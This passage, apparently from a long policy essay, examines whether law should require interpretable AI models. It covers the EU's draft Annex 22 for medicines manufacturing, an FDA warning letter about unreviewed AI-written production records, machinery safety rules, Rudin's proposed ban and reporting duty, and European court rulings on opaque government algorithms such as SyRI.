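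The draft leaves open what to do if a network passes every test but relies on something the reviewer considers irrelevant. For example, the network might detect cracks inside a tablet from a slight change in gloss that no human inspector had noticed. A reviewer who rejected the network for that reason could be losing its main advantage. Here too she could test the connection, by cutting open tablets with the change in gloss and checking for cracks.

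Clause 8 applies only to testing. It doesn't require a stored explanation for every tablet the network rejects in production, although an engineer might want one. It also doesn't favor interpretable models, which would make SHAP and LIME unnecessary.

### Readable models on factory data

An interpretable model is more realistic where a factory uses tables of measurements. Two industrial datasets in the benchmark by Erickson and colleagues support opposite conclusions.

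An explainable boosting machine (EBM) that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age was only slightly less accurate than the best black box. A plant that adds twice the typical error as a safety margin would aim for 8.7 megapascals above the required strength with the EBM and 8.2 with the black box. The plant would use a little more cement with the EBM, but its engineer would get a readable curve for every ingredient, which she could check against what she knows about concrete. The check matters because concrete usually cures for four weeks before its standard strength test, so a bad model could spoil a month of production before anyone noticed.

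The second dataset is about detecting contamination in hazelnut spread, where the EBM's AUC was 0.976 and the best black box's was 0.992. Even a gap of 0.016 could be expensive. If each model's scores for clean and contaminated jars followed two bell curves of equal width, the EBM would have to reject about 32 percent of the clean jars to catch 99 percent of the contaminated ones. The black box would have to reject about 14 percent to catch the same share. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

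The factory can confirm the black box's advantage by opening jars, including those the model rejected, but a bank can't check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The argument for a well-tested black box is therefore stronger for hazelnut spread than for loans. However, neither dataset measures the benefit Rudin's team found while working on New York's power grid, where people who read the models noticed mistakes in the data.

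### When a person checks the model

Under Clause 9, the factory should log the model's confidence in each test result where applicable, and consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is very low. On a line that makes a million tablets a day, a network that returns "undecided" for 0.1 percent of them leaves 1,000 for people to check or throw away. If people check them, the factory should count the cracks they miss along with those the network misses. A confidence threshold also does little to catch a new kind of defect that the network accepts with high confidence.

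Clause 10 covers daily operation. The factory must consider retesting whenever it changes the model, the equipment or the process. It must also watch for falling performance and for inputs unlike those it planned for, which even a dimmer lamp above the belt could cause.

Two clauses let a factory test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The factory must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual job, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. In most experiments, though, people followed a model's wrong advice far too often for their review to justify less testing.

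This can happen even to conscientious reviewers. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (incidents where production departs from the approved procedure). The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. Then a periodic review sorted the ratings by site and found that one site had never received a "high". The model had been trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, while this site did packaging. When an incident report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the model rated the incident low or medium, and some of those incidents should have been rated high.

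The individual reviewer had little chance of noticing. But if a quarter of incidents are normally high-risk, the chance that 20 in a row would all be lower is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. A list of the 20 ratings would therefore have been enough to raise the alarm, without an explanation of any of them. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site, roughly as clause 10 would.

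### The pressure to admit language models

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and many people objected to excluding generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is drafting the annex, responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the event notice, says the comments suggested support for potentially allowing such models, and asks experts what "guardrails" could make them safe enough. It also asks whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

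The agency had also invited academics and other regulators, but industry associations led all six topics on the open day, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). The drafting group met in private on the second day. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the group's key task was to decide whether the rules should depend on a model's effect on patients and products rather than on whether its output is deterministic.

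There is a good statistical argument for that change. The 299-tablet test would work just as well for a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same photograph, because the variation would be included in its miss rate. Drapeau observes that medicines factories already manage plenty of variation in biological tests and in people.

Drapeau sees bigger problems elsewhere, and argues that four of the draft's other controls don't suit language models:

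- A factory can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- A language model's account of its own reasoning is just more output, which may be false.
- The probability that a model gives to its next word doesn't measure whether a statement is true.
- The company that hosts the model may change it without the factory knowing.

The first problem is probably easier to solve than Drapeau suggests. The draft lets a factory collect its test data after training has finished, and a language model can't have trained on an incident report written last week. It may have trained on very similar reports, but most of the reports it processes in use will also be similar to older ones. The hosting problem is more serious, because a factory that doesn't know about a change can't retest the model. The factory would need a contract that fixes the version, or its own copy of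 the model.

Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together. Factories that make sterile medicines already do something like this. They run the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine, and if bacteria grow in the vials, the run fails, whether the equipment or a worker's technique was to blame. For a language model that drafts incident reports, a factory could plant invented references and unsupported claims in the drafts and count how many the reviewer catches under normal time pressure. By the same arithmetic as for the tablets, if a reviewer caught all 29 planted errors, the factory could be 95 percent confident that she misses fewer than 10 percent of errors like those. The result would hold only for that reviewer, that version of the model and that task.

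The published draft still contained the exclusion in early November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

### Production records written by AI

The United States has no counterpart to Annex 22, but its general manufacturing rules already apply to AI. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products, some sold for shingles and genital herpes. The company told FDA inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. In the letter, dated 2 April, FDA found that the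 company had broken the rules by not reviewing these documents.

The inspectors also found that the company had never validated its production process, so it had no evidence that the process reliably made a good product. The company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent never mentioned it. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and approve whatever the AI produces.

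This was an extreme case. The inspectors also saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks the agency objected to the lack of review, not to the use of AI. That seems right, since the letter sets conditions for using AI again rather than forbidding it.

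The FDA did not ask the company to explain how the AI had produced the documents. An explanation would have added little, because a qualified person can check a specification against the regulations and laboratory results, whoever or whatever wrote it. The missing validation is harder for a human reviewer to catch. A reviewer can find a wrong number by reading carefully, but she will notice a missing requirement only if she already knows the rules, and the company had turned to AI because it lacked that knowledge.

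### Machines that work beside people

Factory workers also depend on the models that some machines use to avoid hurting them. The EU's AI Act originally treated many such systems as high-risk and applied its duties to them directly. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU moved machinery to a different list in the Act, so most of those duties will apply to machines only through the separate Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

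The European Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament and the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, but adds that much depends on what the acts contain.

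Lawmakers also changed the definition of a "safety component", the category that makes many AI systems in products high-risk. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the preamble, systems meant only for convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety do not fulfil a safety function. This excludes most quality-control AI, such as a camera that checks phone cases for scratches.

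The tablet camera is harder to classify. Its purpose is quality control, but a missed defect could harm a patient, and the binding definition still includes components whose failure endangers people. But the machinery rules mainly concern people near the machine, and a component is high-risk only if the machine also needs an outside assessment. Most tablet cameras will probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, so Annex 22 would be the main set of AI rules for them.

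Trade unions oppose the change for machinery. Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) imagines a forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise him, and the driver has to brake herself. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC fears that the Commission will weaken the AI Act's safeguards when it transfers them, and that workers will have no equivalent protection until it finishes. It also argues that technical standards can't provide that protection, since they can only explain duties that the law already imposes.

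The complaint about the gap is weaker than it looks. The AI Act's duties for products still on the original list don't start until August 2028 either. If the Commission meets its deadline, forklifts will get their AI rules no later than those products do. The new definition also still covers the forklift's brakes, because they are meant to prevent injuries. The ETUC's main worry about the definition is that lawmakers may narrow it further.

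Its warning about what gets lost in the transfer is better founded. The law's list of AI Act articles that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26. That article sets out the duties of users of high-risk systems, including an employer's duty to tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. General workplace safety law still requires employers to inform workers about risks, but it wasn't written with AI in mind.

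At 10 kilometres an hour, a forklift covers almost three metres a second, so the driver has no time to study a heat map or any other explanation before deciding whether to brake. She needs to know in advance when the system tends to miss people, for instance when they are crouching or half hidden by boxes. The manufacturer can find that out by testing, even if nobody understands the model, but the information protects her only if her employer passes it on.

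## Should the law require interpretable models?

A manufacturer can test a forklift's safety system to find out when it misses people. The main rules for lending, medicine and manufacturing let companies rely heavily on such tests, and none requires them to use a model that people can read. Rudin wants the law to go further and offers two proposals.

The stronger proposal would ban organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. Rudin expects the ban to stop companies from selling recidivism scores such as COMPAS, and possibly credit scores, but she warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

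The weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduces a black box to publish how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task, but would still let it use the black box. Buyers and regulators would see how much accuracy the black box adds, and the organisation would have to try the alternatives. Rudin thinks this might have a similar effect to the ban.

### Who searches, and what counts as equal?

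The proposed ban would apply only where an interpretable model performs as well as the black box, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists. The CORELS algorithm can prove that no rule list does better on given training data, but it can't rule out a better points score, additive model or other type of interpretable model. Rudin puts the burden of searching on the company, which has the data and the staff. The company also has a reason to search badly, because its product would be illegal if an interpretable model matched it.

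The reporting duty creates a milder version of the same temptation. In the benchmark by Erickson and colleagues, the best black box led the explainable boosting machine (EBM) by 277 rating points after the researchers tuned both. A company that tuned only the black box could have reported a lead of 367 points.

Outsiders would search harder than the seller for an interpretable model, as Rudin's team did when FICO opened its credit data to researchers. A regulator could make every seller release data in a similar way, and keep some back to test the models that outsiders submit. That would be easier with loan records than with X-rays, which hospitals can't hand out freely. Rudin also leaves open what happens if somebody finds an equally good rule list two years after the black box went on sale. A company could hardly plan its investments if it might have to withdraw the product at any time.

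Lawmakers would also have to decide how small a difference in performance to ignore. In their study of heart attacks, Bin Tareaf and colleagues ignored differences in AUC below 0.005. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) sets the threshold for a clinically significant difference at 0.05. It predicts that by 2029 black boxes will often fail to beat simple, validated scores by that much at forecasting deaths, readmissions or sepsis. With a margin of 0.05, the ban could therefore remove many hospital models. It would also treat the two models for contaminated hazelnut spread as equal, although the readable one would probably make the factory throw away far more clean jars.

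Small datasets make any margin hard to apply. If two models judge the same n patients, and exactly one of the two is right for 10 percent of them, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(0.10 / n)

With 500 patients, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so a hospital could not tell whether the two models were tied or two points apart. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,840 patients. In a smaller test, the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. An unclear result favours the readable model if the company must show that its black box is better, and the black box if the regulator must show that the two are equal. Rudin's version of the requirement puts the burden on the company. That is reasonable for bail, but harder to defend for cancer screening, where two points could mean many missed tumours.

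A law requiring interpretable models would have to define "interpretable". Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with only light constraints. The additive model with 4,456 terms that Caruana and colleagues built would meet a broad definition, though few people would read all of it. Under a narrow definition, such as a limit of ten rules, interpretable models would seldom perform as well as the black box, so a ban that applies only when they do would seldom take effect. A regulator could instead set a practical test, such as asking ten loan officers to work out the scores for twenty files using only the model.

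The reporting duty doesn't need as precise a definition of interpretability, because a company could list the accuracy of a rule list, a points score and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) side by side and let the buyer decide which is readable enough. A poor comparison would also do less damage in a report, where it misleads a buyer, than under the ban, where it could force a better model off the market or let an unnecessary black box stay.

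### Three rulings against opaque government systems

European courts have approached the same problem by examining whether people can understand and challenge the methods that public authorities use on them, not by comparing accuracy.

French law lets authorities take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would not know the rules behind its own decisions. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which reviews French laws against the constitution, upheld the law but interpreted it as requiring an authority to control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

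The Conseil constitutionnel was stricter about secrecy than the GDPR, under which a court or regulator weighs trade secrets against the applicant's interests. A French authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, or if the algorithm uses sensitive data such as health records. When someone appeals to the authority, it must decide again without relying on the algorithm alone.

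This comes close to a ban on black boxes, with two gaps. A fixed model made of several hundred decision trees does not revise its own rules, so an authority could argue that it may use one, although it would struggle to explain a single refusal "in detail". The conditions also apply only where the algorithm decides alone, and an official who approves every result may avoid them without adding much judgement. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses a students' union's 2020 challenge to the limits on what universities had to disclose about their admissions algorithms. The universities did not have to publish the algorithms, but they had to publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they had used algorithms.

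The Dutch case concerned Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the government used to look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from several public bodies, in up to 17 categories, and gave points for each risk indicator, such as, perhaps, a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year. Rarer indicators earned more points. Anyone who scored above a cut-off was a potential hit and could, without necessarily being told, become the subject of a risk report that stayed on file for two years.

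The State told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI used a "simple decision tree" with validated indicators, but refused to disclose them because people might then adjust their behaviour. Neither the court nor anyone SyRI had flagged could check the State's description. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The legislation allowed the government to link a great deal of data, and nobody could verify whether the model singled out poor people or immigrants. Officials checked for false positives, but the court found this insufficient, partly because they also made the final selection in secret.

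If the State described SyRI correctly, people could have easily understood the model once they saw it. Rudin counts secret models as black boxes, so her ban would have covered SyRI, and the equally accurate alternative would have been the same model made public. For a simple secret model, her ban therefore amounts to a duty to disclose. The Hague District Court, however, refused to order the State to hand over the model and left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for the secrecy.

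The government did not appeal the ruling, and IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* suggests that a court might approve a similar system if it were more transparent. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that authorities kept profiling dozens of low-income neighbourhoods in much the same way after the ruling, using indicators such as being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The minister responsible announced an external review.

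The third case began in Belgium, where a human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the screening of air passengers. Under an EU directive, national units compare passenger records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) bars these units from using self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Officials must check every match by hand. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, and judges must be able to examine those criteria and programs.

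The reasons for a match matter here because false matches can far outnumber true ones. If 100 out of 100 million passengers were dangerous, criteria that caught 90 of them but also flagged 0.1 percent of everybody else would produce about 100,000 false matches. An officer who doesn't know why the program flagged a passenger has little to check. With so few true cases, nobody could validate the program very precisely either.

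Lawyers disagree about what the ban on self-learning systems covers. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads it as limiting the use of such algorithms to develop the criteria. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), finds it ambiguous and thinks machine learning may still be acceptable under very strict conditions. A network that developers trained once and then froze cannot change its own criteria. But the court also said that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, and freezing a network doesn't make it less opaque.

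In October 2023, the Belgian Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* struck down part of the Belgian law and upheld the rest on condition that authorities interpret it in a certain way. The European Commission spoke of "huge operational challenges" and did not intend, for the time being, to take action against other countries whose laws fell short of the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

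The French and EU rulings are stricter than Rudin's ban in one respect, because their limits on self-learning systems apply however accurate those systems are, while she would allow any black box that outperformed the readable alternatives. All three rulings concern the state, though, and have little bearing on a bank or a hospital. *Epistemic Compression* predicts that by 2031 regulators such as the FDA will move towards favouring interpretable models for high-stakes decisions that AI makes on its own. There is little sign of this yet, and even the EU's cautious draft for medicines factories would accept SHAP and LIME.

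### Are algorithms held to a higher standard than people?

Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object to holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. A judge who refuses bail gives her reasons, but nobody can inspect the process in her brain that led to the decision, and her reasons may be rationalisations. On this view, an algorithm should only have to give the kind of reasons that people expect from each other. Gerards makes a related point about the profiling of air passengers. Officers who draw up criteria from experience are also prone to stereotypes, and their profiling is not obviously more transparent than an algorithm's.

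Rudin has a good reply to the objection that human judges are black boxes too. Her ban applies only where a company can replace its model with a readable one that works equally well, and nobody can do that with a judge's brain. A widely used model also repeats the same mistake in every court, while judges differ. The objection is stronger when the alternative to an accurate black box is a less accurate person, but Rudin's ban would allow the black box there unless a readable model matched it. The objection doesn't affect the reporting duty, which doesn't require a model to be understandable.

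Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) is a more general challenge. She argues that people mostly want to understand a model in order to do something else, such as prevent discrimination or have good grounds to rely on a result, and that they can often pursue those aims in other ways. The heart attack study supports her argument. Its EBM was readable, but the researchers had to count errors to learn that it missed far more heart attacks in women than in men.

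Krishnan's argument counts against both of Rudin's proposals. A clinic that knew the EBM's AUC was 0.001 below the best black box's would still not have known how well either model worked for women. But counting errors requires outcomes, which are missing for refused borrowers and misleading for patients like the asthmatics with pneumonia. Tests also can't replace understanding, because a passenger needs to know the criteria to decide whether she has a case. So a law that adopted either proposal would still need to require tests for each group.

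### Would disclosure invite gaming or end investment?

The Dutch State defended SyRI's secrecy by arguing that people game what they can see. Rudin's answer is that people can raise a well-designed score only by really improving. This works for some inputs. A defendant cannot change his age, and he can keep his record short only by not getting caught again. It works less well for fraud. The Dutch neighbourhood projects looked at water consumption, among other things. If an office treats very low water use as a sign that nobody lives at an address, and publishes the threshold, a fraudster can leave a tap running to stay above it.

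However, the risk of gaming is a reason to keep a model from the public, not to make it complicated. A welfare office could use a short points score, show all of it to auditors and judges, and publish the criteria without the thresholds. Under the EU ruling on passengers, judges may similarly see evidence that the authorities withhold from the passenger for reasons of state security. Gaming is therefore an objection to the ban only to the extent that the ban requires publication. It is barely an objection to the reporting duty, which requires a company to publish an accuracy figure but lets it keep its formula secret.

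The argument that secrecy pays for research also applies mainly to the ban. Rudin would replace licence fees with a lump sum for whoever develops an interpretable model, and then release the model to everyone. She thinks this would appeal to academics and charities. It could also save public money. If 500 courts each pay $20,000 a year for a secret score, they spend $50 million in five years, and a lump sum of $10 million would save them most of that. But a single payment doesn't cover the later work that models need. Epic, for instance, replaced its sepsis model after four years. A public funder would also have to pay for maintenance for as long as anyone used the model.

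A company could also lose customers over a bad report, but only if its black box was hardly better than a free alternative and customers were therefore getting very little for their fees.

### Tests, appeals and damages

A law could also allow any type of model. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to certify AI systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, under agreed protocols. They propose this as a replacement for post hoc explanation and exclude inherently interpretable models from their critique, so their paper doesn't show that certification is better than Rudin's proposed ban.

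A legal duty to test models would have to deal with missing outcomes, since a bank doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. A bank that refuses 50,000 people a year could lend to a random 1 percent of them, or 500 people. If 30 percent of these borrowers defaulted, the bank would know the default rate among all the people its model refuses to within about 4 percentage points. At a loss of 3,000 euros per default, the experiment would cost 450,000 euros. Some banks could afford that, but no hospital could run a similar experiment, because it would have to send asthmatic patients home at random to find out how many die.

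A right to contest a decision before a human helps people whose files contain errors, as OQ believed hers did. The French rule is a good example to follow because the authority may not simply repeat the algorithm's answer. But reviewers may see few of the mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 5 percent of them appeal and reviewers correct 60 percent of those cases, 30 people get the right decision. People flagged by SyRI often could not have appealed, since they didn't know about the report.

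Liability would address Rudin's complaint that companies profit from a model without paying for its mistakes. Proving that a mistake caused harm is difficult, though, as Glenn Rodríguez found with the one on his COMPAS form. Lawmakers could instead make the company prove that its model was not to blame. A company with a readable model could do so more cheaply, so the rule would encourage such models without having to define them. It would achieve little for small losses, because hardly anyone would sue over a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

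| Measure | False entry in one person's file | More errors for one group | Misleading pattern, like the asthma rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on black boxes | Easier to trace, if the person can see the model | Needs a separate test | An expert reader may notice it | Hard to define and enforce |
| Duty to report | No help | Helps only if the report covers each group | Helps only if the buyer switches to a readable model | The company may report a poor comparison |
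| Outcome testing | Little help | Strong, if records show who belongs to which group | Old records miss it, and trials may be unethical | Missing or rare outcomes |
| Right to contest | Strong, if the person knows about the decision | Weak, since each appeal concerns one case | No help | Few people appeal |
| Liability | Helps if the loss is worth a lawsuit | Possible if many people sue together | Works only after the harm | Hard to prove the cause |

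No single measure covers all three kinds of failure, so a legislature would need at least two. Outcome testing with a right to contest covers the first two kinds, but someone would have to inspect the model to find the asthma problem. The reporting duty could be added for private companies at little cost, provided that someone outside the company can rerun the comparison.

A ban on black-box models is easiest to justify for public authorities that make predictions from tables of records. An authority often holds the data, so it can organise the search for an interpretable model, and it doesn't need licence fees to recover the cost. Defendants also can't choose another court if they distrust the model it uses, whereas borrowers can try another bank.
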